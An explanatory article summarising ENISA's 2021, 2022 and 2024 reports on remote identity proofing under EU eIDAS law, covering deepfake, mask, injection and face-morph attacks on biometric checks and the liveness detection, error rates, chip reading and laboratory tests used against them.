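# ENISA's reports on remote identity proofing and attacks with deepfakes, morphed photos and injected video

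## What remote identity proofing is and what ENISA studied

Remote identity proofing means establishing a person's legal identity without meeting them. Usually the person uses a phone or webcam to show a passport or identity card and then their face, and a company decides whether the document is real and whether the face matches it. Banks do this before opening an account for a new customer. Gambling sites, rental companies, ride-hailing platforms and the firms that issue certificates for electronic signatures do it too.

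The European Union established ENISA, its Agency for Cybersecurity, in 2004. Since 2013 ENISA has supported the European Commission and the member states on trust services, such as electronic signatures, seals and time stamps.

ENISA published its two main studies of remote proofing ten months apart. *Remote ID Proofing* (2021) is an overview of methods, national rules and risks. *Remote Identity Proofing* (2022) covers how impostors attack the process and the defences against them. The agency returned to this subject in March 2024.

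### One applicant, five steps

ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, had described identity proofing in three steps. When ENISA asked providers what they did, the answers varied so much that the agency drew up a more general scheme of five steps: initiation, collection of evidence, validation, binding, and issuing of proof. A woman with a passport and a smartphone might go through these steps to get a certificate that lets her sign contracts online.

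At initiation, the provider picks the policy that applies to the applicant's case. The policy sets how much certainty the check must provide, which law governs it, what evidence is acceptable and how long the provider keeps its records. The provider tells the applicant what data it will collect and asks her to agree. It also tests her equipment, because a poor camera can cause a genuine passport to be rejected later.

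She then supplies the evidence by filming or photographing her passport and recording her face. Software reads the printed text and the machine-readable zone, the lines of coded characters on the data page. If her phone has a near-field communication (NFC) reader, it can also read the passport's chip. Some providers ask for more evidence, such as proof that she controls a phone number or bank account, or look her up in an official register.

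In the validation step, the provider checks whether the passport is genuine and its contents accurate. This is fairly easy if the passport has a chip, because the issuing state has digitally signed the data and any alteration invalidates the signature. If there is no chip, the provider has to judge holograms and fine printing through a camera and know what each country's documents should look like. Some companies ENISA interviewed for the second report kept databases of more than 10,000 acceptable document types.

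In a separate step called binding, the provider checks whether the woman on camera is the person the passport belongs to. It compares her face with the photo on the passport's page or chip and runs liveness detection, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera.

Each step catches frauds that the other misses. A forged passport with the forger's own photograph in it will pass the binding step, because the face matches, so validation has to catch it. A recently stolen genuine passport may pass validation, even though the definition ENISA borrowed from ETSI requires that evidence be neither counterfeit nor misappropriated. The provider can check a database of stolen documents, if it has access to one, but the owner may not have reported the theft yet. In that case, only the face comparison can prevent the thief from getting a certificate in someone else's name.

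If the checks succeed, the provider issues its proof. According to ENISA, this can be a yes or no, perhaps with a confidence score. It can also be a set of verified data about the person, or a credential they can reuse elsewhere. The three middle steps need not follow a fixed order, and a provider may repeat them before it decides.

ENISA places identity proofing one step before identification and authentication, which rely on the identity that proofing creates. When an applicant returns a week later and enters a PIN, the system checks that she is the person who enrolled, but does not check again who that person was. Even a well-built login will therefore keep accepting an impostor who got through proofing, because the impostor is the person who enrolled.

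### Why EU law requires the check

The legal duty comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS. A certificate for electronic signatures ties a signature to a named person or a pseudonym. The certificate is qualified if it meets the regulation's content requirements and comes from a trust service provider that a national supervisory body has granted qualified status. A signature based on a qualified certificate and made with an approved device has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, and every member state must recognise it. An impostor who passes the identity check as someone else can therefore sign for that person across the EU.

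Under the regulation, an accredited auditor, called a conformity assessment body, inspects each qualified provider at least every two years at the provider's expense. If a qualified provider breaches the rules and causes damage, the law presumes that it acted intentionally or negligently unless it proves otherwise. With a non-qualified provider, the person claiming the damage must prove intent or negligence.

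In its original wording, which the EU amended in 2024, Article 24(1) gave providers four ways to verify the identity of someone applying for a qualified certificate:

- (a) The applicant, or an authorised representative in the case of a company, appears in person.
- (b) The applicant uses an existing electronic identity of level substantial or high, for which they appeared in person at some earlier point.
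- (c) The applicant uses a qualified certificate for a signature or seal that a provider issued under (a) or (b).
- (d) The provider uses another method that is recognised at national level and offers "equivalent assurance in terms of reliability to physical presence". A conformity assessment body has to confirm the equivalence.

Under (a), (b) and (c), the provider or an earlier issuer has met the applicant in person at some point. Only (d) allows a certificate for someone whom neither has met, and checks of a passport and face by camera normally fall under it. The article does not define how to measure equivalence, and national authorities came to interpret (d) differently.

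The words "substantial" and "high" in (b) refer to the assurance levels in Article 8. An electronic identity at level low gives limited confidence in who someone is, and its controls are meant to reduce the risk of misuse. Controls at level substantial should reduce that risk substantially, and those at level high are meant to prevent misuse. Each level applies to the whole electronic identity, including how the issuer delivers it and how the holder logs in, so a careful passport check is not enough by itself to reach level high. ENISA nevertheless saw a trend towards describing remote proofing in the same terms. One identity provider told the agency that it used human-backed review of pictures and video for level substantial and also read the document's chip for level high.

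### The methods in use around 2021

The benchmark for all remote methods is an in-person identity check, which ENISA acknowledged has weaknesses. The clerk may lack training in foreign documents or give in to a bribe or a threat, and often nobody keeps proof that the check took place. If the in-person check is poor, "equivalent to physical presence" is a less demanding standard than it sounds.

The remote method most like an in-person check is a video call with an operator. The operator follows a script, asks the applicant to show her identity document, may ask why she is applying, and can have her read out a code sent by text message. Screenshots go into a log. Software may help read the document or compare faces, but the operator decides.

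Automatic proofing, informally called "selfie-ID", involves no live conversation. The applicant films her document and face, and algorithms do the validation and binding. ENISA found that the amount of human involvement varies. Some versions have no operator, some have an operator who steps in when the software cannot decide, and others have an operator who checks every case for attacks the software missed.

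Other methods rely on proofing that someone else has already done. The applicant can log in with a national electronic identity or a bank identity, and the provider takes over the verified data. ENISA pointed out that the result can be no better than the original identity. The applicant can also sign a piece of one-time data with an existing qualified certificate. However, point (c) accepts only certificates issued under (a) or (b), and a second provider has trouble finding out which method the first one used. ENISA considered the rule practically impossible to follow across providers, and most providers used the method only for their own earlier certificates or as one factor among several.

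Many providers combined methods. One described a procedure in which the applicant talks to an operator by video, receives a text message with a link to an automatic check on her smartphone, and then makes a bank transfer through an emailed link. The operator reviews all of it before confirming her identity.

The survey behind the 2021 report is now dated. Of the 30 trust service providers that answered, 23 already used some form of remote proofing. Operator video was the most common method, used by 11 providers. Electronic identities came second, and only 4 providers used an automatic process based on a selfie and a picture of the document. Nine planned to introduce operator video and six an automatic method. By contrast, among identity providers, companies that specialise in proofing and sell it to many industries, 63% used automatic methods and 25% used operator video.

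Regulation probably explains much of that gap. With few exceptions, countries did not accept purely automatic checks for qualified certificates, though some accepted them when banks identified customers under anti-money-laundering rules. Only 11 of the 27 supervisory bodies told ENISA that they had already accepted any remote proofing methods under eIDAS. The service providers ENISA interviewed for its 2022 report had all switched to fully automatic or hybrid systems, but in the survey for the same report, half of the organisations that used remote proofing still reported plain video calls.

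### How ENISA made the two reports

ENISA published the first report on 11 March 2021, in a package of five on eIDAS. It was meant as an overview and as guidance for anyone assessing a remote proofing method, including banks and other users outside eIDAS. It set no requirements, but was meant to inform a technical specification that ETSI was preparing. Little had been written about threats to remote proofing, so ENISA sent questionnaires to supervisory bodies, conformity assessment bodies, trust service providers, banks, identity providers and data protection authorities. It received 80 answers and reviewed them alongside national laws and existing standards.

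ENISA added the second report to its publication list on 20 January 2022 and released a version with minor changes and clarifications that June. This report was narrower and more practical than the first. It aimed to describe attacks in detail, test the security controls that the first report had proposed, and add countermeasures. The study team reviewed the literature, interviewed stakeholders and ran an 18-question online survey that received 22 responses. On 15 July 2021, ENISA and the consultancy PwC presented the preliminary findings at a workshop, with scenarios that included deepfake video and silicone masks. ENISA's *Remote Identity Proofing*, a news item from the following day, puts attendance at over 180.

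The 2022 report concentrates on face impersonation, which attacks the binding step. ENISA chose this focus because it considered document forgery an old and well-studied problem that the signed chip solves. The chip only helps when the document has one and the applicant has a device that can read it, and ENISA itself described the worldwide spread of electronic documents as still severely limited. Panellists at the workshop estimated that about 80% of attacks target identity documents, so the report may have focused on the smaller part of the fraud at the time, though it does cover document checks among the countermeasures.

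ENISA also left out insider threats, such as a disgruntled or deceived operator, along with general hacking, privacy and data protection. It excluded lookalikes and plastic surgery as possible but implausible, and methods that rely on an existing electronic identity or certificate because an attack on them is ordinary credential theft. The report does not explain where to buy a mask or how to feed a false video into a camera stream. The omission of insiders matters most for the legal question. ENISA's objections to face-to-face checks included bribery and manipulation of the clerk, so a fair comparison would have to count these risks for remote checks as well.

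Many of the people who informed the study sold the technology. The acknowledgements list FaceTec, IDnow, Innovatrics, Thales, Ubble, Veriff and Yoti, among others, alongside the French and German cybersecurity agencies and a researcher from the University of Cagliari. The bibliography includes fraud reports by IDnow and Veriff. Such companies see attacks every day that outsiders never see, so their evidence is hard to do without. They also benefit if the attacks look dangerous and their products look effective. ENISA acknowledged that the opinions in the study rested mostly on its dealings with technology providers and other stakeholders, and that laboratories needed to do more evaluations to verify claims about effectiveness.

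ENISA gave a similar warning about the survey, whose results "may not be truly representative of the industry and academia". The 22 respondents were nine technology providers, eight organisations that used the technology and five researchers. ENISA reported the answers mostly as percentages of each group, so a single respondent accounts for between 11 and 20 percentage points. For example, the 33% of technology providers that offered video with an operator were three companies.

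## Presentation attacks, injection attacks, deepfakes and face morphs

An impostor needs a substitute for the victim's face and a way to get it into the provider's system. People often confuse the two. A deepfake is one such substitute, an image or video of a person created or altered with machine learning. Presentation attacks and injection attacks are ways to get a substitute into the system. In a presentation attack, the impostor shows the camera something false, such as a photo, a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, the impostor feeds false images or video into the system in place of what the camera captures.

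A deepfake can be used in a presentation attack or an injection attack. Suppose a thief has stolen the passport of the woman who wants a signing certificate and made a deepfake video of her. In a presentation attack, the thief plays the video on a screen and films the screen with a phone. In an injection attack, the thief makes the provider's app receive the video as if the phone's camera had just recorded it. The screen's flatness and any glare can help the provider catch the presentation attack. An injected video lacks these signs because no camera filmed a screen, but the thief needs control of the device and usually more technical skill.

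An injected video does not have to be a deepfake. ENISA's *Remote ID Proofing Good Practices* (2024) lists genuine recordings among the material that attackers inject, such as footage of a person completing an earlier authentication. Software that searches for traces of synthesis would find none in such footage, because it shows a real face and was simply recorded earlier.

### How ENISA classified the attacks

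In an annex to its 2021 report, ENISA listed nearly 40 threats by the step of the process they affect and gave each one a code. T_FACE_AI stands for an AI-generated video in place of the applicant's face. T_DOC_AI is the equivalent for the identity document, including imitations of holograms and other features that change with the viewing angle. T_DATA_INJECTION stands for data that an attacker sends into the system, bypassing the capture software.

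These entries overlap. ENISA's T_FACE_AI and T_DOC_AI both cover placing a screen or projector in front of the camera as well as replacing the camera's video stream directly, so an injected deepfake fits two codes. Listing injection separately still made sense because an attacker who bypasses the capture software also avoids any checks it runs on the phone, and can repeat the attack on an industrial scale.

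In the 2022 report, ENISA named four "face presentation attacks": photo, video replay, 3D mask and deepfake. It used the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC 30107, under which the attacker presents something, called the attack instrument, to the capture device in order to interfere with the biometric system. ENISA wrote that video injection "is not a presentation attack instrument", because nobody physically presents the video to the camera. The report still covered injection, and said that market players considered it the most promising attack method.

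The two positions are compatible, though they fit together awkwardly. ENISA had sorted the attacks by material, and three of the four materials (photos, videos and deepfakes) can be either presented to the camera or injected. If ENISA had kept strictly to the ISO definition, it would have had to leave out injection, which the industry saw as the best way to use these materials.

The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI (2023), defined presentation and injection attacks differently from ENISA. Their joint release used "presentation attack" for masks and make-up, and "injection attack" for deepfakes and 3D models, whether the attacker films the manipulated images on a screen or inserts them into the video stream. A deepfake on a screen is therefore a presentation attack for ENISA and an injection attack for ANSSI and BSI, so counts of injection attacks may not be comparable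 if they use different definitions.

ENISA clarified its classification in 2024 by separating instruments from methods. A presentation attack can use many instruments but only one method, holding the instrument up to the camera. For injection attacks, ENISA listed three instruments (a recording, a face morph and a deepfake) and four methods. The attacker can install a program that imitates a camera, run the app on a simulated phone, alter the app's behaviour while it runs, or intercept the data on its way to the provider. Attackers can combine these methods.

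The 2024 report also has a class for attacks on identity documents, which an attacker can likewise present or inject. ENISA follows INTERPOL in separating false documents from genuine ones used fraudulently. False documents include counterfeits, altered originals and "pseudo documents" that no recognised authority issues. Fraud with genuine documents includes using one obtained by theft or blackmail, or posing as an owner whom the impostor resembles.

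### What each attack costs and where it fails

ENISA's estimates in the 2022 report were rough, and it put a price in euros on only one item.

| Attack | Cost | Main difficulty | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | Negligible | Finding a good picture, though social media helps; most liveness detection catches it | Camera or injection |
| Video replay | Low, but higher with a 4K screen | Finding footage in which the victim makes the movements the provider asks for | Camera or injection |
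| 3D mask | About €3,000 for a ready-made mask of nobody in particular | Getting a detailed scan of the victim's face, and the skill to reproduce it | Camera |
| Deepfake | No price given; needs computing power | Finding enough images of the victim; producing good quality in real time | Camera or injection |

A flat photo lacks depth and moving shadows, so attackers print the face as a paper mask and cut out the eyes to show their own blinking. ENISA wrote that this fools even some fairly advanced systems. Software used to recognise screens by their visible pixels, but a modern high-resolution screen can be sharper than the camera filming it. ENISA considered attacks with such screens "extremely viable".

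The €3,000 mask is realistic but less useful than one might expect for the price, because it shows a face the maker chose and so cannot match a particular victim's passport. A mask that resembles the victim requires detail that is hard to get without the victim's cooperation. The cheaper mask could work with a forged passport showing the same invented face, but a forger could also just print their own photo in the passport. The mask would only help by hiding the forger's identity.

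People do not reliably spot masks. In a mask test at the 2021 workshop, ENISA showed participants 11 images, and the 143 responses averaged three mistakes. The participants were judging images on a screen rather than questioning an applicant, so the result is only a rough guide to how operators perform.

Deepfakes are made mainly with two kinds of neural network, which ENISA described in its 2024 report. An autoencoder learns to compress images of faces to their essential features and rebuild them. It can then combine what it has learned from a source face and a target face into a synthetic face. A generative adversarial network consists of two competing networks. One generates images and the other compares them with real examples, and the feedback makes the generated images steadily more convincing. ENISA also mentioned research on "disentanglement", which separates a face's identity from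 its pose so that a user can make the same synthetic person move however they want.

Live deepfakes are the most troublesome kind for providers. Software replaces the attacker's face with the victim's in real time, sometimes with a matching voice. A pre-recorded video fails if the operator asks an unexpected question, but ENISA noted in 2022 that random questions may not help against a live deepfake, because the attacker can answer them.

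At the time, ENISA thought that good live deepfakes needed a lot of computing power, and that most systems needed hours of training on a large set of the victim's images. But it also described digital puppets that attackers could animate from as little as one photo, and phone apps that already made fairly convincing deepfakes. It expected the obstacles to shrink further. By 2024, it attributed the growth of injection attacks partly to rented computing power, publicly available tools and criminals who sell attacks as a service.

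Attackers can also fake documents in live video. ENISA's 2022 report describes software that overlays a document's security features, with realistic reflections, on a plain piece of paper.

All of these attacks benefit from bad filming conditions. ANSSI and BSI pointed out that a remote attacker chooses the lighting, camera quality and frame rate, and may use them to hide flaws that a better picture would show. ENISA's 2021 catalogue has a separate entry for this, which also mentions deliberately limiting the bandwidth.

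### Frauds with a real face and a real document

Some frauds involve no false material. ENISA's 2022 report describes a car dealership in the United States where customers had to pose with their identity documents as part of the "store procedure". Someone was using the sessions to open cryptocurrency accounts in the customers' names without their knowledge. The documents were genuine, the customers were alive and their faces matched. The customers were misled about the purpose of the sessions, and neither "presentation attack" nor "injection attack" describes this kind of fraud well.

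Lookalikes are another example. In 2021 ENISA warned that biometric systems could confuse twins, and even other relatives if the photo was old, noting that some French identity documents remained valid for up to 15 years. ENISA left lookalikes out of its 2022 and 2024 reports, but added in 2024 that they are "often seen among family members". Relatives can also borrow a passport more easily than strangers can, so the case may deserve more attention than it got.

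### Face morphs

A face morph is a single photo that blends two people's faces. Face recognition may identify it as either person, which lets each assume the other's identity, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explained when it released guidance on morphs in August 2025.

The most serious use of a morph is in a passport application, before remote proofing begins. For example, Anna, who has a clean record, applies for a passport with a photo that blends her face with that of her accomplice, Beth. The photo looks enough like Anna for the official to accept it, and the authority issues the passport in Anna's name. Beth then uses the passport to apply online for a signing certificate as Anna.

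The provider finds that the document is genuine. Reading the chip doesn't help, because the state's digital signature shows only that the photo hasn't changed since the passport was issued, and it was already a morph then. Liveness detection finds a living person, and the face comparison can succeed because the photo contains Beth's features. Beth may still fail if the blend favours Anna or the provider demands a very close match, but all three checks can work as designed and still produce the wrong result. This is neither a presentation attack nor an injection attack on the provider, because Beth showed the camera her own face and a real passport, and the morph was introduced earlier, at the passport office.

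ENISA's first two reports contain very little about morphed passport photos. In 2021 ENISA used the phrase "digital morphing" when it recommended storing video of the proofing session, so that the provider can later examine it for masks, make-up or digital manipulation. Examining that video would not expose a morph in the passport. In 2022 ENISA gave governments more relevant advice, though without discussing morphs as such. It suggested that they take passport photos on site, or have certified photographers sign them digitally and send them to the authority. It noted that some countries accept only digital photos, in which manipulation is easier to find, and it proposed storing pictures from several angles on the chip.

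In its 2024 report, ENISA covered face morphs that an attacker shows to the camera or injects, and said that morphs are often used in injection attacks. It explicitly excluded morphs that get into a document when the state issues it, which are harder for a provider to deal with.

NIST's guidance supports ENISA's advice on photos. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations*, wrote that trusted photo capture can reduce the threat significantly. They recommended detection software where an authority cannot arrange trusted capture, and judged that some of it was now accurate enough for operational use. According to CADE's summary of the guidance, *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud*, some morphs have odd textures around the eyes or lips, but others get past both human reviewers and automated systems. Phone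 apps have made morphs easier to produce.

Detection software comes in two types. Single-image detectors examine only the suspect photo, which is often all a passport office has if applicants supply their own pictures. Two-image detectors compare the suspect photo with another photo of the person. A remote proofing provider has both the passport photo and a live picture of the applicant, so it could use a two-image detector, provided the live picture is not fake.

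According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, NIST's Mei Ngan said in May 2026 that one of the leading two-image detectors would catch roughly 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos. Single-image detectors still had trouble with unfamiliar types of morph.

How useful a 72% detection rate is depends on how rare morphs are. Suppose that 20 of 100,000 applicants have a morphed passport photo. The detector would catch about 14 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest people, roughly 70 for every morph caught, so a provider could not simply reject everyone it flagged. Ngan suggested running the detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards, which would at least show how many real morphs there are. According to its *FATE MORPH* project page, NIST has also begun to test software that tries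 to recover the original faces from a morph, which could give investigators a lead on the second person.

### How common the attacks are

ENISA's evidence from 2021 suggested that most fraud was simple. The workshop panellists who estimated that about 80% of attacks involved documents also estimated that providers refused about 6% of identities as fraudulent. They reported that most attackers presented a fake document or showed someone else's face on a screen. ENISA concluded in its 2022 report that the main attacks were low-tech and unlikely to succeed, though attacks with masks and injected video had increased in recent years.

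These figures are biased towards crude fakes, which are easy to notice, because a company can only count the attacks it detects. A deepfake good enough to pass would be recorded as a genuine customer until someone discovered the fraud. The estimates are therefore better evidence that simple attacks were common than that sophisticated ones were rare.

The survey for the 2022 report recorded the opinions of very few people. Five of the eight respondents from organisations that used remote proofing (62%) named deepfakes as the face attack that worried them most for the future, as did three of the five researchers. The groups disagreed about which attacks worked best at the time. Technology providers put deepfakes ahead of 3D masks by three votes to two, and organisations using the technology put 3D masks ahead by the same vote. These one-vote margins are too small to make either order meaningful.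 Researchers considered photos and video replays the most frequent attacks and the most likely to succeed.

After an exercise in which workshop participants ranked future attacks, ENISA wrote in the workshop annex that the deepfake was "probably overrated as its chances of success are not very high", because even very good deepfakes still suffered from distortion and other practical problems. This does not really conflict with the survey, since ENISA was judging the technology of 2021, while survey respondents were naming what they feared for the future. By 2024 ENISA was describing deepfakes as hard to distinguish from genuine footage, though it added that no method was perfect and that video remained harder to synthesise than still images.

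ENISA surveyed stakeholders again while preparing the 2024 report. They considered deepfake presentation attacks and injection attacks the two hardest biometric attacks to mitigate, according to the report, which cites a briefing from ENISA's 2023 workshop in Amsterdam. This does not contradict the earlier finding that most attacks were simple, because an attack can be hard to stop without being common.

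ENISA stated in the main text of its report that injection attacks surged in 2022 and were about five times as frequent as presentation attacks. A note in the margin gives the source as the operations centre of iProov, which sells face verification and which ENISA thanked for contributing to the report. At the 2023 workshop, iProov's Andrew Newell said that injection attacks on mobile devices had risen 149% between the first and second halves of 2022, according to Biometric Update's *ENISA workshop surveys remote identification security threats possible fixes*.

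iProov may well be right about the direction. But its figures describe attacks on its own customers, and a rise could partly reflect new customers or better detection. A growth rate of 149% also means little without the number of attacks at the start. The figures are reasonable grounds for testing a system against injection, and poor grounds for estimating how often a typical bank will face it.

ENISA reported in 2024 that about nine in ten attempts to fake an identity in some member states still involved documents. This is compatible with iProov's ratio, which compares two routes into the system rather than attacks on documents with attacks on faces. ENISA also cited a demonstration in which the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, used a manipulated identity document to get past an online video identification service and open a test person's health record.

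## Liveness detection and the other countermeasures

Liveness detection can show that a living person is in front of the camera, but not who that person is. A thief who shows a stolen passport and their own face should pass the liveness check but fail the face comparison. If the thief wears a good mask of the passport's owner, the mask will match the photo, so the provider relies on liveness detection to identify the face as fake.

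Live deepfakes complicate liveness detection because a living person is behind the fake face. Providers therefore need to check that the images are genuine as well as look for signs of life.

### Active and passive checks

Active checks ask the applicant to do something, such as turn their head, smile, read out random words, follow a moving object with their eyes or bring their face closer to the camera. An earlier recording is unlikely to show the right response. Some requests also exploit weaknesses in deepfake software. In 2022 ENISA recommended asking applicants to move quickly and to put a hand in front of their face, because the software struggles to keep up with fast movements and handles the overlap badly. In 2024 ENISA added that deepfake networks have trouble with faces seen diagonally, because their training data contains few such views.

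Passive checks require no action from the applicant. Some providers told ENISA that they ran more than 90 automated checks on each video. The main signals in ENISA's 2022 and 2024 reports have different weaknesses:

| Signal | Why it should expose a fake | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Skin texture | Paper and screens have a different fine texture from skin | High-quality 3D masks can pass |
| Reflection from skin | Mask materials reflect light differently | Make-up can hide the difference |
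| Colours flashed on the applicant's screen | A real face reflects each colour as it appears | Some stakeholders said deepfake software can add the tint instantly |
| Pulse | Blood flow slightly changes the skin's colour, which a mask usually cannot reproduce | Faking a pulse in video is difficult, but not impossible |
| Depth | A photo or screen is flat | A 3D mask has depth, and few phones had dedicated depth sensors |
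| Lip movements | Deepfakes often match mouth shapes to sounds poorly | The applicant has to speak, and the software may improve |

A provider can estimate depth from an ordinary camera, without a depth sensor. As a real face comes closer, the nose grows faster in the picture than the ears, whereas all parts of a flat photo grow at the same rate.

Many of these signals are faint, so ENISA recommended minimum standards for lighting, resolution and frame rate. It also found that some providers analysed 100 frames or more, while others used two to four to save data and reach customers with slow connections. A pulse is a change over time, so a few frames contain much less information about it.

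Many of the providers ENISA interviewed thought that active checks made fraud harder and more expensive, but these checks also annoy applicants, and some give up. Passive checks are easier for applicants, but ENISA warned that they may be less effective against injected photos, replayed video and deepfakes. It cited *Seeing is Living?*, a 2022 USENIX Security paper by Li, Wang and colleagues, which tested commercial liveness services with deepfakes and found that most had no deepfake detection. The paper does not show how current products perform.

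### Random requests and live deepfakes

When discussing replayed video in 2022, ENISA wrote that random real-time requests make the system much harder to fool. This seems to conflict with the doubts it raised in the same report about using random requests against live deepfakes.

An attacker with a recording needs footage of the right movements in the right order. If the provider asks only for a turn to the left and a turn to the right, there are two possible orders. With five different gestures there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so someone who prepared a single video has a 1 in 120 chance of having the right one. An attacker using a live deepfake doesn't have this problem, because they can make each movement when asked.

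Random requests can still help indirectly against live deepfakes. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard, explains that prepared videos are the best fakes because the attacker has time to remove their flaws. Fakes made live usually have many defects that software can detect. Random requests make prepared videos impractical, so the attacker has to make the fake live. ISO/IEC suggests more than a hundred possible orders may be enough. The provider's server has to choose the order and encrypt the instructions, or the attacker could read or change them in advance.

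This defence depends on live deepfakes remaining visibly worse than prepared ones, but ENISA wrote in 2022 that common software was approaching the frame rate of an average camera. In 2024 it described a tougher approach called GOTCHA, which uses a series of increasingly difficult requests. The applicant might have to poke a cheek, show part of the tongue or change the lighting, while the system adds distortions or light patterns. A deepfake that passes one request may fail a later one, but a longer series also makes genuine applicants more likely to fail, especially people with disabilities. ENISA told providers to weigh accessibility against the difficulty for attackers.

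### What the error rates mean

Two rates describe how well liveness detection works. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks it wrongly accepts. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it wrongly rejects.

If 100,000 people apply and 1,000 of them are attackers, a system with an APCER of 5% and a BPCER of 2% accepts 50 attackers and refuses the other 950. It also refuses 1,980 of the 99,000 genuine applicants, so about two thirds of the people it refuses are genuine.

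The provider can usually make the system stricter, but more genuine applicants will fail. If an APCER of 1% meant a BPCER of 6%, only 10 attackers would pass, but the system would refuse 5,940 genuine applicants. It would refuse 99 more genuine applicants for each of the 40 additional attackers it stopped. A bank may accept that for a large loan, but an online shop probably would not.

Requiring applicants to pass several checks means rejecting more genuine users. With five independent checks that each wrongly reject 1% of genuine users, about 4.9% will fail at least one. If passing any one check is enough, attackers will look for the weakest. ENISA recommended using several techniques together, but said in 2024 that they should have the same false acceptance rate.

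An APCER applies only to attacks like those in the test. Suppose a laboratory tries 900 photos and 100 masks, and the system stops every photo but accepts 50 masks. Its overall APCER is 5%, but half of the attackers with masks would get through. In 2022 ENISA warned against applying a result for one type of attack to another, and said results also depend on the test conditions and the evaluator's experience.

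A low attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) for masks and screens does not assure a provider that its software will detect injected video. The laboratory may have measured only how well the software detects glare, flatness or the texture of silicone. ISO/IEC 30107, the standard for testing liveness detection, does not cover injection attacks.

### Error rates in face comparison

Face comparison has its own error rates. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of mismatched faces that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine matches that it rejects.

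One company told ENISA in 2022 that its software had a FAR of 0.3%, compared with 2–3% for people. At those rates, if 1,000 thieves used their own faces with stolen passports, the software would accept three of them and people would accept 20 to 30. ENISA pointed out that even the "normal" level of a German guideline, which ENISA equated with level low under eIDAS, requires a FAR of 0.03%, a tenth of the rate the company claimed for its software.

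The comparison with people is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from one company with an interest in the result and because a FAR depends on which faces the tester pairs. A thief who picks the passport of someone who looks similar is more likely to be accepted than one who uses a random passport. A low FAR also does not protect against a good deepfake, which is made to match the victim's photo.

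### Checking that the video comes from a camera

To stop injected video, providers need to examine where the images came from as well as what they show. ENISA recommended a dedicated app, because it can inspect the device more closely than a web page can. The app can check that it is running on a real phone and compare the video with the phone's motion sensors. If the picture shakes but the sensors detect no movement, that suggests the video was injected. An attacker who simulates the phone on a computer can fake the sensor readings too, but has to make them fit the video.

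ENISA's 2024 report divides these controls into preventive and detective ones. Preventive controls make it harder to replace the images. For example, a cryptographic proof can be attached to a picture when the camera takes it, so that the provider can recognise a substitute. ENISA described such methods as still under development. Developers can also scramble an app's code to make it harder to analyse, or have the app shut down when it detects that someone has altered the phone or the app's behaviour. ENISA acknowledged that a skilled attacker can overcome some of these protections.

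Detective controls look for traces of injection, such as a video resolution that does not match the supposed phone or visual flaws typical of synthetic faces. ENISA also suggested treating a perfectly constant frame rate as a possible sign of a deepfake, because the frame rate of a live camera feed normally fluctuates a little.

All of these checks are difficult because the attacker controls the phone or computer. In its draft, ISO/IEC wrote that an app cannot be sure its data came from the trusted camera. Encryption protects the images on their way to the provider, but if the attacker swaps them beforehand, the app encrypts and sends the fakes. ISO/IEC therefore recommends defences against both the injection method and the injected material, so that an attacker has to beat both.

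Providers can also look for patterns across many sessions. Attackers tend to reuse a method that works, so ENISA recommended checking locations, network addresses and times, and looking for the same face under several identities. These checks can work even when every image is genuine. In the car dealership fraud, for example, ENISA noted abnormal traffic from the dealership.

### How laboratories test injection detection

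Laboratories had no standard test for injection attacks until October 2024, when the European standards body CEN approved a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. The specification is provisional and initially valid for three years. An ISO/IEC draft builds on it and describes a test in detail, though its figures may change before publication.

The laboratory and developer begin with a document listing the threats that the product should withstand. The laboratory then tries to inject something, starting with simple material. The draft has three levels:

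| Level | Kinds of injected material | Injection methods | Time for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, basic | None required | None required | Developer's self-assessment, or 2–3 days at a test centre |
| 2, substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
| 3, high | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

The result is a pass or fail, with no APCER. An attack counts if the laboratory succeeds once and can repeat it. This suits injection attacks, because a criminal who finds one reliable method can automate it, however well the system blocks other methods on average.

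The laboratory also scores each successful attack by the effort it takes. Points depend on time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge, access to the product and to the victim's biometric data, and how closely anyone supervises the session. Suppose a moderately skilled attacker needs under a week to develop a deepfake attack and under a day to repeat it, using ordinary equipment, public information and pictures from social media. Development scores 3 points for time and 2 for expertise, and so does repetition. The total before any points for supervision is 10, the bottom of the "basic" range. A product at level 2 has to withstand attacks scoring up to 39. Attacks scoring 40 or more do not count against it, so a product can pass level 2 even if there is a known attack that defeats it but is difficult to carry out.

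The test includes genuine users, because a product could block every attack by refusing everyone. ISO/IEC gives a BPCER above 15% as an example of a result too poor to pass. That limit is generous, since a product with a BPCER of 15% would refuse 14,850 genuine applicants in the earlier example.

CEN's specification covers only injection attacks, so a provider that passes still needs a separate test for masks, screens and other presentation attacks. The specification also excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms, although these are among the main ways to protect images from tampering.

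Commercial testing is recent. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), the laboratory iBeta now offers tests up to level 3, and the international standard should follow in 2027. Another planned standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, is meant to make deepfake detectors' test results comparable.

### What a document chip proves

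A passport chip gives the provider much stronger evidence than a picture of the data page, because the state's signature exposes any alteration. A separate check can show that the chip is not a copy. Some chips contain a sharper photo than the printed one, which makes the face comparison more accurate. In 2022 ENISA considered a correctly protected chip almost impossible to forge with existing technology, but warned that future quantum computers could break the cryptography.

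The chip's signature does not prove that the person holding the passport owns it, or that the photo was not already morphed when the state issued the document. Three of the eight organisations using remote proofing in ENISA's survey named a stolen genuine document as the document attack most likely to succeed. A thief with a stolen passport only has to imitate the face on it, so liveness and injection detection become more important as chips make forgery harder.

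Many providers cannot rely on chips. ENISA reported in 2024 that some EU countries prohibited private companies from reading them, and that attackers could target those countries. Switzerland allowed chip reading in online identity checks.

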